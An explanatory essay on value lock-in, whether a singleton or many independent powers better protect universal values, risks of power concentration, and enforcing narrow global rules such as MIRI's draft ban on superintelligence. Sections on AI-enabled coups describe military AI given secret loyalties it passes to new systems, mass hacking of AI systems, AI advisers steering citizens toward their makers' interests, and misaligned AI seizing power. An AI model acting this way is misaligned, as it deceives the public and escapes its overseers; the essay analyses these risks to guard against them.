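| No bad region anywhere | 30% chance | 0.0006% chance |

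A universalist who simply adds up good and bad has no reason to prefer a singleton to ten separate regions, or the reverse. Someone who mainly fears that every region will be bad should strongly prefer the ten regions. Someone who insists that torture must happen nowhere should prefer the singleton, even though it has a 70% chance of being bad everywhere.

The figures for ten regions also assume that they make their mistakes independently. If all ten share the same blind spot, they offer no more protection than a singleton. Regions could also become more alike over time without anyone ruling them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which people's values shape the AI systems they use. Those systems shape institutions, which then shape people's values. Under some conditions, the population converges on values that suit few or none of its subgroups.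 The effect is worse in networks where a few people have very many connections.

### Can good regions correct bad ones?

Someone who cares only about the expected share needs a further reason to prefer ten regions to a singleton. One possible reason is that a good region might pay others to behave better or lead them to reform by example.

Suppose that after the ten regions have settled on their values, each bad one has a 20% chance of reforming if at least one other region is good. Each region starts out bad with probability 0.7, and the chance that at least one of the other nine is good is about 0.96. Reform therefore raises the expected good share by 0.7 × 0.96 × 0.2, or about 0.13, from 0.30 to about 0.43. A singleton would need about a 19% chance of reforming itself when bad to match this.

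But contact with bad regions can also corrupt good ones. If each good region had about a 45% chance of turning bad whenever at least one other region was bad, the whole gain from reform would vanish. Corruption has to be more than twice as likely as reform to cancel that gain, because most regions start out bad. If each region had a 70% chance of starting out good, a 9% chance of corruption would be enough to cancel it.

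Japan shows how competition can undo restraint. While it was fairly isolated, it almost completely suppressed the use of guns. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government began to rearm with guns, presumably because it feared conflict with foreigners. Japan's earlier policy might have survived if a singleton had enforced it everywhere.

Over many generations, small differences in these rates matter more than the starting point. If reform were the only possible change, all ten regions would eventually become good unless all ten started bad, so the expected good share would approach 97%. When there are many regions and both changes continue, the good share settles near r/(r + c), where r is the chance of reform per generation and c is the chance of corruption. If r is 0.2, the good share settles at about two thirds when c is 0.1 and at about 31% when c is 0.45, barely above the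 30% at the start.

The case for diversity depends on whether good values tend to spread through contact between societies. Nobody knows at what rate they would spread in the distant future. The abolition of slavery is an encouraging case, but the pressure towards locust-like values would work against the spread of good ones.

### Distributed power can lock in bad values too

Correction also requires the regions to remain open to change. The ruler of one country could use the technology described above to lock in its values permanently, even if other countries remained independent. If this happened in all ten regions, the expected good share would stay at 30%. People in the good regions would then have no more hope of reforming the others than the subjects of a bad singleton would have of reforming it.

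Space settlement might have a similar effect if star systems turn out to be easier to defend than to attack, which MacAskill thinks is more likely than not. For example, a defender could surround a system with a cloud of dust, and ships hitting it at close to the speed of light would suffer violent explosions. If settlers could claim whatever they reached first, the groups that were strongest at the start would then keep most of the resources indefinitely. Auctioning the resources instead would favour whoever was richest at the time.

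MacAskill doesn't count this alone as lock-in, because ideas could still spread between star systems that nobody could conquer. But a ruler could block those ideas by controlling what his subjects heard. *AGI and Lock-in* gives a related example of lock-in, in which independent groups spread through space in different directions until global coordination becomes permanently impossible.

A reader of MacAskill's summary raised the opposite possibility, that immortal rulers or AI institutions with conflicting values might keep fighting one another. Values would then keep changing, but those that prevailed would be the ones that helped their holders fight, and they needn't be better.

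### Could a singleton protect moral reflection?

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. If he is right, refusing to create one may only mean that someone else does. One response would be to create a singleton that protects moral debate and leaves the most important questions open.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could be good to have an institution that only a few approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection, can change. It might stop anyone from seizing the world while people are still debating, or from settling distant galaxies before people have decided how to use them. This kind of stability could preserve a dictator's wishes, but it could also preserve everyone's right to argue, and it might protect people who stop to think from being outcompeted.

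This idea resembles the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and then think carefully about what to do with the future. Stocker points out in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that making the world safe from nuclear war might require a global government. In that case, the founders would have to decide whether to create one before the reflection, which is supposed to answer that kind of question.

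They would also have to decide who takes part and what counts as an argument, and these choices could determine the result. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* considers a person who would confidently reach different values each time she reflected on morality. Nothing about her would settle which result was really hers, and if she committed to the first one, she might lock in values by accident. A civilisation that reflected only once would never find out whether it had the same problem.

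Having several independent regions could show how much results vary and let people learn from different ways of living. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson endorses MacAskill's call for more experiments with policies and institutions. But independent regions may experiment too little, because the people who live through a failed experiment bear most of the harm while everyone else also learns from it. A singleton could divide the experiments among regions and compensate those harmed, although it would also decide which experiments to allow.

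### What if the universalist is wrong?

So far, "good" in these calculations has meant good by the universalist's own standards. If those standards are mistaken, she may want to prevent the changes that would improve the world. For example, a slave owner doing the ten-region calculation in 1750 would have counted abolition as corruption.

MacAskill recognises that locking in one's values can seem responsible. Someone who believes in democracy doesn't want to leave the future open to fascism. But a fascist can reason the same way about democracy, and may be just as confident.

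A universalist who is unsure of her values has more reason to wait before locking them in. Suppose she is 60% sure that they are right, and that the world is worth 1 if the right values govern it and 0 otherwise. Locking in her values now is worth 0.6. If open debate would lead to the right values 80% of the time, waiting is better as long as the risk of someone else locking in the wrong values in the meantime is below 25%. If she were already 80% sure, waiting would not be worth any such risk. So the answer depends heavily on how much she trusts her own judgement, and people have been very confident about moral views that now seem appalling.

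This is a reason not to fix one set of values permanently, but it doesn't always favour distributed power. If rivals are likely to lock in something terrible before the debate ends, a singleton that prevents this may be the better way to keep the debate open. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes MacAskill as wanting the values to be open-minded and morally exploratory if lock-in will happen anyway, but thinking it would be even better to remove the risk of lock-in altogether.

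Someone who is uncertain can also hedge. Suppose she gives 80% credence to a view on which value grows in proportion to resources, and 20% to a view on which 1% of resources is enough to achieve nearly all possible value. If the two views' scales are comparable and each runs from 0 to 1, setting aside 1% of resources for the second view loses 0.008 in expected value and gains almost 0.2. Forethought recommends giving a small fraction of resources to views that are this easy to satisfy, though it leaves open how to compare them with views on which more resources always add value. A singleton could hedge like this, but its rulers might never think of the neglected view. If one person in a hundred held the correct view, a ruling group of ten people chosen at random would have only about a 10% chance of including one of them, while a group of a thousand would almost certainly include some.

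MacAskill also suggests making new global institutions explicitly temporary, so that they must be approved again after, say, twenty years. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution should expire after nineteen years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements, and this helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations for a permanent agreement began five years later.

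MacAskill warns that groups might waste enormous resources competing for influence as the renewal date approached. It is also unclear who would enforce the expiry date. Intelsat's members were sovereign states that could have left, but if the rulers of a singleton refused to give up power after twenty years, nobody else would be strong enough to make them.

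## Would concentrated power serve the values that justified it?

Even if a universalist's values are correct, so that she couldn't lock in an honest mistake, she still has to ask who would hold the power to enforce them. A movement for a singleton might have millions of sincere members, but a few people, or the AI systems working for them, would probably end up running the singleton. Their values might differ from the movement's from the start, or change once they were in charge.

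### Who ends up in charge?

Suppose that 10% of people would abuse absolute power, and that they are ten times as likely as everyone else to seek it. About 53% of the people seeking it would then be abusers. If abusers were also twice as likely to succeed, because they would lie and kill when others wouldn't, they would make up about 69% of those who got it.

These numbers are invented, but Rose Hadshar makes the general argument in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. She thinks people who are willing to seize power quite likely have other bad traits too, and that some might want to cause harm. She also considers the more hopeful possibility that reaching such a position might take unusual competence, and that someone might take power reluctantly because rivals were racing to build unsafe AI. She doesn't find this compelling, but she offers no data on actual rulers for either side.

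The strength of this effect depends on how people get power. A lottery would pick an abuser only 10% of the time. A coup favours people who will break the law and betray their colleagues. Elections probably fall in between, because voters can reject a candidate they distrust but can only choose among people who want the job.

*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* explains that dictators have usually preferred loyal officials to talented ones, because the generals who win wars are also best placed to start a coup. So even a ruler who sincerely wanted to end torture everywhere might give the job to people he chose mainly because they never contradicted him.

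### How rulers' aims change

A ruler can start with good intentions and gradually abandon them. 80,000 Hours points out that secure rulers have no incentive to keep promoting other people's interests and face no consequences for stopping when those interests become inconvenient. In Forethought's main model, even a sole ruler with the same preferences as everyone else spends nothing on shared goods.

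Successors make the problem worse. If each new ruler has an 80% chance of keeping the founder's aims, those aims have about a one in three chance of surviving five successions. AI might preserve a ruler's aims permanently, but it would preserve whatever he wanted when he set it up, which might be long after power had changed him.

Secure power could also make rulers gentler. Autocrats repress people partly because they fear losing power, so a ruler who was certain to keep it would have less reason to torture dissidents, although he might still do so out of spite or fanaticism. If AI made the world extremely rich, he could also let everyone live in luxury while giving up little of his own wealth. That might satisfy most people with parochial values, but it would not satisfy universalists if the ruler allowed terrible things to happen elsewhere.

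### Why a universal cause suits impostors

A politician who promises to save everyone can appeal to more people than one who promises to enrich a single village, so even a power-seeker who cares about nobody has good reason to adopt a universal cause. If sincere leaders and impostors would all give the same speech, listeners can't use it to work out which kind of leader they have.

Universalists are also easier to cheat than people with parochial values, because they care about outcomes that are harder to check. Villagers can see whether a promised well was built, but people who were promised an end to torture across the border have to rely on reports from whoever now controls that side.

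Hadshar imagines how a group might control such reports. In her scenario, a company called Apex AI helps to run a council that oversees all American AI development. When the president proposes blocking Apex's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict that China would then overtake the United States and the economy would collapse, and the proposal fails. AI advisers, most of them made by the merging companies, tell citizens who ask that the merger serves the national interest. Apex appeals to a national cause, but a group could use a threat to the whole world in the same way.

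In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bryan Caplan argues that the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement believes that the world faces a grave danger that only great sacrifices can avert. He particularly fears that exaggerated worries about catastrophe will lead people to create a world government, which then becomes totalitarian.

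But some dangers are real, and impostors can cite them as easily as imaginary ones. Caplan grants that if humanity were doomed without decisive action, a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. A comment under Bayesian Investor Blog's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) recommends assessing each claimed threat accurately, since would-be totalitarians have a motive to exaggerate threats.

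### When rulers no longer need soldiers and officials

Even the most powerful dictators have needed other people to fire on crowds, arrest opponents and collect taxes. Those people can refuse, resign or tell a journalist. If a ruler needs 1,000 people to carry out an illegal plan in secret, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.004%. If AI systems did most of the work and only ten people had to know, the chance of secrecy would be about 90%.

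Real people watch what their colleagues do rather than deciding independently, and many armies have obeyed terrible orders. But a ruler who depends on soldiers has to consider what they might refuse to do. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that autonomous weapons could remove this limit. Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10 million drone army* reports his concern that one person might command a force that never questions an unlawful order.

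*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that a small group could use AI to seize power. Hadshar describes several ways to gain control of enough military AI systems. A government might train them to obey the head of state instead of the law. Someone at an AI company might give them a secret loyalty, which they could pass on to the systems they help build. Or a group with a large advantage in hacking might take over many of them at once. Those seizing power might not need to control the whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the rest not to intervene.

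Automation could also make it harder to remove the new rulers. If machines did all the work, strikes would have no effect. Governments now have a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy and productive, because productive citizens pay more tax. That reason would disappear if AI companies supplied nearly all the revenue. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a dictator could use an automated army and police force to suppress uprisings.

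All this would be more dangerous in a singleton. Hadshar points out that no institution today makes all the important decisions, so a group that seized one government might still be far from controlling the world. A singleton would already hold the highest level of power, so a single successful coup could capture it.

Some writers doubt that rulers can so easily stop depending on other people. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* notes that AI systems still need engineers and data scientists to run them. Officials can also resist being watched. China's Zero Trust system searched more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, but local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Officials can apply such pressure only while the state needs them.

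*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because machines can only simulate loyalty and automation will leave many citizens unemployed and angry. The unemployed may not be much of a threat if they have no labour to withhold and face a robot police force. Unreliable machines are a more serious problem, because a ruler needs them to obey even if they feel no loyalty. A comment under *AI-enabled coups* suggests that anyone who seized power with AI would have to trust it and would struggle to control it using humans. Misaligned AI systems might then take power from the dictator, but that wouldn't return it to the people who had wanted a singleton in order to help everyone.

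### Soviet rule in the name of the world's workers

The Bolsheviks took power in Russia in 1917 promising to free workers everywhere, and in 1919 they founded the Communist International to spread the revolution to other countries. By then they had closed Russia's elected Constituent Assembly, in which they held only about a quarter of the seats. In 1921 they crushed a revolt by sailors at Kronstadt, a naval base that had been a stronghold of the revolution. The sailors were demanding freely elected workers' councils.

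Leon Trotsky had seen part of the danger early. In 1904, when he opposed Lenin, he warned that the party's organisation would replace the party, its central committee would replace the organisation, and a dictator would finally replace the committee. He joined the Bolsheviks anyway in 1917 and helped crush the Kronstadt revolt. Stalin exiled him in 1929, and one of Stalin's agents murdered him in 1940.

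Stalin starved millions of people and kept many others as slave labourers, yet ruled until he died in 1953. In Caplan's account of what followed, Nikita Khrushchev killed far fewer people, freed most of the slave labourers and admitted some of Stalin's crimes, which demoralised the party. Other leading communists removed him and suppressed discussion of the party's past, but they didn't bring back mass murder. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took over in 1985, began moderate reforms that got out of control, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

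Caplan thinks the system ended because new leaders were unwilling to go on sacrificing lives and wealth for it. He doubts that it ended because it worked badly, since the regime was very secure while Stalin was starving people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. If he is right, people escaped a tyranny because their rulers' aims changed, but only after several decades.

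The case fits all four explanations for why power might not serve the values used to justify it. Ruthless people may have had an advantage in the struggle for leadership, power may have changed the leaders, the cause may have attracted impostors, and the party had removed most of the checks on its leaders. We can't tell from one case how much each mattered. Historians still disagree about how far Stalin believed in communism.

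We also can't infer from the Soviet case how often universalist movements produce tyrannies. The case is famous partly because it went so badly, and Russia had also been through a world war, a civil war and centuries of autocracy. Britain's campaign against the slave trade had a universalist aim too, but the politicians who ran it could lose an election. The contrast suggests that checks matter, although the two countries differed in many other ways. The Soviet case does show that a movement can aim to free the whole world, have many sincere members and still give absolute power to someone like Stalin.

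### How much would a world government add to the risk?

In his chapter, Caplan gives a 5% chance of a lasting totalitarian world government in the next thousand years. His estimate depends heavily on whether separate countries survive, because their existence would demoralise the regime's future leaders. He also estimates the chance under other assumptions.

| What Caplan assumes | His estimate |
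|---|---|
| Nothing beyond what we know now | 5% |
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

So he thinks lasting totalitarianism is 250 times as likely if all countries merge as if their number never falls. His estimates also imply that he gives such a merger at most a 20% chance, because a 20% chance of a 25% risk would account for his entire overall estimate of 5%.

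Caplan admits that the figures involve guesswork. They rest on his explanation of what happened in Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Maoist China, and on his judgement about how a world without other countries would differ. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* uses a highly simplified calculation to put the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, and describes this estimate as very uncertain.

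Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically, so his 25% estimate mostly concerns whether a world democracy would decay. National experience is somewhat reassuring, since according to Hadshar, democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship and mature ones almost never have coups. But even a 0.03% annual risk of decay would add up to about 26% over a thousand years. Modern democracies haven't existed for nearly long enough to rule out a risk that small, and none has governed a world without foreign countries.

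### Could an early singleton prevent a seizure of power?

Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does, because it could stop any country or company from using a technological breakthrough to conquer everyone else. Caplan replied that modern communications make it highly implausible that anyone could keep a breakthrough to themselves long enough to do that.

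Hadshar takes the possibility more seriously. If AI systems began to do AI research, the leading developer might pull so far ahead that it could outgrow the rest of the world combined. She calls this speculative and thinks competitors might catch up.

Suppose a singleton formed by consent has a 25% chance of becoming totalitarian, but prevents anyone else from taking over the world. It reduces the overall risk only if the chance of a takeover without it is above 25%. Caplan, who puts the risk at 0.1% if countries stay independent, should reject the singleton. Someone who thinks an AI company or government has a 40% chance of taking over the world should accept it. They disagree mainly about how long one group can keep a technological lead.

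Another advantage of forming the singleton early is that rulers would still need soldiers and officials, who could insist on safeguards. The safeguards would be hard to keep after machines had replaced these people.

Two commenters on a post by Caplan at Econlib argued about how well a constitution could restrain a world government. One said that governments already ignore written limits readily, and would do so even more if their subjects had nowhere else to go. The other replied that a planned world federation would be harder to take over, because it would have no established army to corrupt and no foreign enemy to justify emergency powers. But a ruler without foreign enemies can invent domestic ones, as Stalin did when he had loyal communists shot as traitors.

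### Many states can become many tyrannies

Keeping countries separate doesn't guarantee that any of them will be free. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI could make dictatorships more stable and turn liberal democracies authoritarian. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems under different kinds of government and found that the features that enable authoritarianism don't correspond neatly to the type of government. These features include huge central databases, shared administrative and military systems, and weak oversight, and they don't require especially advanced AI.

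Caplan agrees that several tyrannies could be stable together. In George Orwell's novel *1984*, three totalitarian states control the world and fight one another forever. Their leaders would see only misery abroad, so foreign travel wouldn't shake their faith in the system. Caplan thinks the main danger to such regimes would be secession, since each new country might become free and make the others look bad.

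So his argument for independent countries depends on at least one of them being noticeably better than the rest.

### How far should universalists trust their own side?

The earlier model assumed that complete control was worth 1 to a holder, meaning that its values would govern everything. Suppose instead that the holder's side takes control without a fight, but the new rulers may betray its values and behave as badly as the torturers, at −2 per unit. A holder that has 30% of the world now can compare this gamble with leaving the others alone.

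| What others do with their resources now | e | Trust needed in its own side's rulers |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly as much good as the holder would do | 0.9 | 98% |
| Nothing of any value | 0 | 77% |
| Serious harm | −2 | 30% |

A universalist therefore needs much less trust in her leaders to support giving them power when her rivals are terrible. An impostor who can't persuade her that he is honest can instead persuade her that the other side is monstrous, which reduces the trust she needs from 98% to 30%. So when leaders want more power, she should check what they say about the enemy especially carefully.

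She also has to ask how trustworthy the people who gain control would be after years of competing for it. Her fellow campaigners may be honest and kind, but that is little evidence about who would end up in control. Her own confidence isn't strong evidence either, since the torturers' supporters presumably trust their leaders too. It would be better evidence if the leaders had accepted real limits when they could have avoided them, for example by obeying a court that ruled against them or by leaving office on time. Good behaviour while they are weak is less informative, because an impostor would behave well then too.

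In the divided world, if the neighbours went to war to stop the torture, even their own army might not share that aim. Some of the neighbours don't mind the torture, and the general who won the war might be one of them. If the farms were profitable, he could keep them running for himself, and the neighbours who had wanted to close them would no longer have an army to send against him.

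## Can enforcement be limited to a few universal rules?

The neighbours could avoid depending on a conquering general by supporting an authority that enforced only one rule, or a handful, and otherwise left everyone free to live as they liked. In the share model, a ban of this kind achieved two thirds of the gain from complete control when other people's conduct was worth −2 per unit.

### Bostrom's code and his quiet enforcer

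The self-enforcing moral code that Bostrom describes needs no government, because its followers reward one another with better treatment. Whether people join depends on how many already have and how easily they can cheat. Suppose a person would gain 10 units of benefit a year if everyone treated her well, and would lose 2 by following the code. If followers always recognise one another, she gains by joining once more than 20% of people have joined. If followers expose only half of the people who pretend to follow the code, joining honestly is her best option only when more than 40% have joined. If they expose only one pretender in ten, joining honestly is never her best option, because even when everyone else follows the code, a pretender can expect 9 units and an honest follower gets 8.

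The neighbours couldn't count on such a code to stop the torture. The torturers might value torture at more than 10, and they can trade with each other across half the world, so they would lose little if outsiders treated them worse. The same mechanism could also spread a bad code, such as one that required torture, if enough people began by rewarding torture.

Bostrom's other example of light government is a superintelligent machine that enforces only "background conditions", such as security. He allows that some singletons would have the faults of large human bureaucracies, including micromanagement and a tendency to expand their own powers, but warns against assuming that all would.

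But a machine that people rarely notice could still be extremely powerful. To step in only when necessary, it would have to detect when someone was preparing to break a rule and be able to stop anyone who tried. People might also find it hard to correct an authority whose decisions they couldn't see.

### Many communities under one framework

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a more familiar kind of limited government in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought a minimal state could provide a framework for what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* calls "a constellation of communities". According to Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), he argued that people's relationships are so complex that nobody could plan one ideal pattern for society, even if such a pattern existed. He therefore thought people should be free to form many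 kinds of communities, including highly illiberal ones. The state would prevent communities from attacking one another and protect each person's right to leave, as Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* explains.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks a state would protect this framework poorly, and he prefers anarchy. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports two of his reasons. The state would have to collect taxes, which might ruin communities that produce little surplus, and protecting the right to leave would require it to make further decisions. For example, a woman who has worked on a commune's farm for twenty years may be unable to leave without some of its money. The state would have to either regulate the commune's property by making it pay her or accept that her right to leave may be worthless.

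The blogger Scott Alexander imagines a similar world in Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard reveals unknown islands where any group of like-minded people can found a community under its own charter. A united government, "UniGov", has an army that stops communities from invading one another. UniGov also stops them from causing harm across borders, for example by emitting too much carbon, and from broadcasting to communities that don't want to listen.

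UniGov also protects people inside each community. Anyone who wants to leave can go to a nearby UniGov embassy and get a free ticket out. Communities may turn newcomers away, but UniGov's own capital accepts everyone. Alexander sees that this isn't enough for an abused child, who may not know she can leave or may think she is wicked for wanting to. So UniGov enforces strict laws on raising children and sends a teacher to tell every child about the other communities. It also taxes people who move away to avoid paying for schools that their children have already used.

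Alexander says that UniGov does very little apart from its work on children and taxes, but a universalist cares most about that work. People with parochial values also want protection from invasion, pollution and unwanted broadcasts. The right to leave and the laws on children protect people from their own communities, and UniGov needs officials in every community to enforce these protections.

Even these rules protect only victims who can leave once somebody tells them how. The torturers' animals can't do this, so the neighbours would have to add a rule for them, and the torturers might then demand a rule of their own. Alexander fears something like this. He distinguishes a strict principle, under which governments may stop only violence and theft, from a loose one that covers indirect harm to society, and argues that the loose one would restart the old fights over how other people live.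 The neighbours could reply that torture is plainly violence, but the torturers don't agree that the principle protects animals.

### Why one rule can require enormous power

Agreeing on a short list of rules wouldn't guarantee a weak enforcer either. The power an enforcer needs depends on the strongest party that wants to break a rule, and on how well that party can hide. Enforcing a single rule against something a nuclear-armed state badly wants takes enough power to make that state obey, whereas a thousand rules about shipping lanes need little force because captains don't want collisions.

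Secrecy makes this worse. Suppose breaking a rule is worth 10 to the offender. If the enforcer catches half of all offenders, a penalty of just over 20 is enough to make the offence a loss on average. If it catches 1%, the penalty has to exceed 1,000, which may be more than the offender has to lose. The enforcer then has to catch more offenders by searching more places or watching more people. Carlsmith's limits on locust-like values would face both difficulties, since the locusts could be strong as well as hidden.

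States sometimes avoid the problem by banning only what they can detect. The 1963 test-ban treaty, for example, allowed underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. A universalist would find such a compromise hard to accept, since torture is just as bad for the victim when it is hidden.

A detailed proposal for a single prohibition comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement that would prohibit anyone from developing superintelligence, defined as AI so far beyond human abilities that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Most of the agreement's fifteen articles deal with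 making that prohibition work.

| What the draft would require | Why the ban needs it |
|---|---|
| No new AI trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations, and approval for anything above 10²² | Nobody can reliably predict an AI's abilities before training it, so the amount of computing serves as a substitute |
| Registration and monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip | It would take 16 H100s about two years to reach the forbidden amount |
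| Monitoring of chip factories and control of sales | Unregistered chips could supply a secret project |
| Limits on research into better AI methods and chips | Better methods would let small groups of chips do what only large ones can do now |
| Interviews with researchers and checks on where they work | A few people with ordinary equipment could do some of the forbidden research |
| Up to 20 inspections of suspected sites in each country every year | Some owners won't register their chips |
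| Sanctions, then sabotage or military attack as a last resort | Inspections don't stop open defiance |

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) expects other countries to join later. Even countries that never joined could be attacked if they tried to build superintelligence, so the prohibition would bind every country. MIRI argues that the plan could work even if some countries refused to join, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could detect and deter violators outside it.

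Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse several of these powers, including the tracking of researchers. They think the current course is more dangerous, because if a company built a controllable superintelligence, between one and ten people might end up in charge of it. They also say the political will for their plan doesn't exist yet.

### A ban on tormenting digital minds

Suppose some computer programs can suffer, and universalists want a single rule against tormenting them. Inspectors might use many of the tools in MIRI's draft, but their task would be harder.

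MIRI's draft can exempt small groups of chips because they would take years to train a forbidden AI. But no group is small enough for a ban on torment to exempt safely. Suppose, for illustration, that one H100 can run one mind at ten times human speed. Then 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could produce 160 years of suffering every year. A ban that covered only larger installations would leave this legal or undetected.

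Inspectors would also have trouble recognising torment. Training an AI with 2025 methods requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so the wiring is evidence of training. But a tormented mind and a happy one might need the same chips, wiring and electricity. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one isn't doing something dangerous. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledges that it is hard to tell harmless AI activity from dangerous activity. Inspectors looking for suffering would also have to know which programs can suffer and what hurts them.

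One of the draft's methods could even do harm. Inspectors would rerun some of the computations that chip owners had declared, to check that the results matched. If a computation included a mind in agony, rerunning it would repeat the agony.

The draft requires owners to switch off their chips when inspectors can't be sure the chips are doing only permitted work. Under the same policy, an authority that protected digital minds could shut down any computer whose owner couldn't prove that no mind running on it was suffering. In a society that depended on computers for everything, an authority with that power would come close to ruling.

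The authority would probably want to control research too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. If that rate continued, in three years a training run that needs 16 chips today would need less than one. Similar progress with digital minds would let people hide more of them in smaller machines, so a rule against cruelty could lead to restrictions on computer science.

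Whether the ban justifies such an authority depends on how bad the harm is. Take the earlier holder with 30% of the world, and suppose the ban ends the harm unless someone captures the enforcer and makes the whole world as bad as the torturers' half. If other people's conduct is worth −2 a unit, the holder should support the ban as long as the chance of capture is below about 61%. If it is worth only −0.1 a unit, the chance has to be below about 3%.

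### Limits on the enforcer

Several safeguards could reduce the chance of capture or the damage it would do. One is to check compliance without learning much else. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving each other's former missile factories, but they couldn't enter the factories. Inspectors of AI chips might similarly check that only slow cables connect the chips, which would prevent large-scale training, without looking at what the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues also hope for tamper-resistant devices on the chips, which they think would take two to five years to develop. Some could let the enforcer disable the chips remotely. The owner would keep her secrets, but she could use her computer only with the enforcer's permission.

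Dividing the enforcer's power is another safeguard. Suppose two governments decide independently, and each has a 20% chance of backing an abusive action and an 80% chance of backing a justified one. If both have to agree, they take the abusive action only 4% of the time, but the justified one 64% of the time. If either can act alone, those figures rise to 36% and 96%.

MIRI's draft uses both arrangements. The United States and China would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, and both would have to approve an inspection of a suspected site, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Yet any country in the coalition could attack a suspected violator without the council's prior approval. The council would review the attack afterwards, but if condemning it required consensus, China and the United States could each block a ruling against itself. These vetoes would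 give the two leading powers some protection from each other, and other countries much less.

It makes more sense to put an expiry date on an enforcer's special powers than on a rule such as a ban on torture, because torturers could wait for the ban to lapse. For example, in MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could tighten the computing limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would end after thirty days unless the council approved it.

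The agreement would have no end date, although the council would hold a review conference every three years. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence. This makes sense if superintelligence threatens everyone, but it means leaving would not free a country from the main rule.

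A right of appeal could help if the judges were independent. Under the draft, a country that believed another had misused force could demand an explanation within five days. It could then take the dispute to the Executive Council, where the country that had attacked it might help decide the case. Ordinary people would have even less protection, because only governments could bring these complaints.

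### How existing agreements work

The Chemical Weapons Convention is an encouraging example of a narrow rule with a limited enforcer. Its members have declared 97 production facilities to inspectors, who have verified the destruction of most of them. Any member can ask for an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. If a serious violation continues, the convention's governing bodies can recommend sanctions and refer the case to the United Nations, but they have no army. Countries can withdraw with 90 days' notice. Governments probably accept such a weak enforcer partly because most of them have little use for chemical weapons.

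Nuclear weapons are more attractive to governments, and the rules on them have been harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues report that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and that international inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities with the help of over 1,400 cameras. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the treaty. North Korea left the treaty and tested a weapon in 2006, and United Nations sanctions didn't make it disarm.

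Some states have also used force to stop others from building nuclear weapons. The United States and Israel reportedly sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges with a computer virus in 2010, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They acted against a weaker country, much as Britain burned slave ships in Brazil but backed down when it faced the United States.

No international AI treaty yet fully binds any state. The closest is a convention from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that it requires members to make sure AI doesn't undermine democratic institutions. The convention opened for signature in September 2024 but still wasn't in force two years later, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (25 September 2026). It needs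 five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, and only the European Union had ratified it. The European Parliament had approved ratification by 455 votes to 101, as Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* reports.

The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have signed the convention, but until they decide whether to ratify it, signing only obliges them not to defeat its purpose. Portfolio adds that even once the convention is in force, the regular conference of its members will not be a court and will not be able to impose sanctions. The European Union's own AI law binds companies, but only those that do business in the EU.

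### Rules for settlers light-years away

Distance would make all these methods much weaker. If settlers 100 light-years away broke a rule, the news would take 100 years to reach Earth. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would then take another 1,000 years to get there. If the settlement doubled its resources every 50 years and nothing limited its growth, it would be about four million times as rich by the time the ship arrived as when it broke the rule. An enforcer far stronger than the settlers at the start might then have no chance against them.

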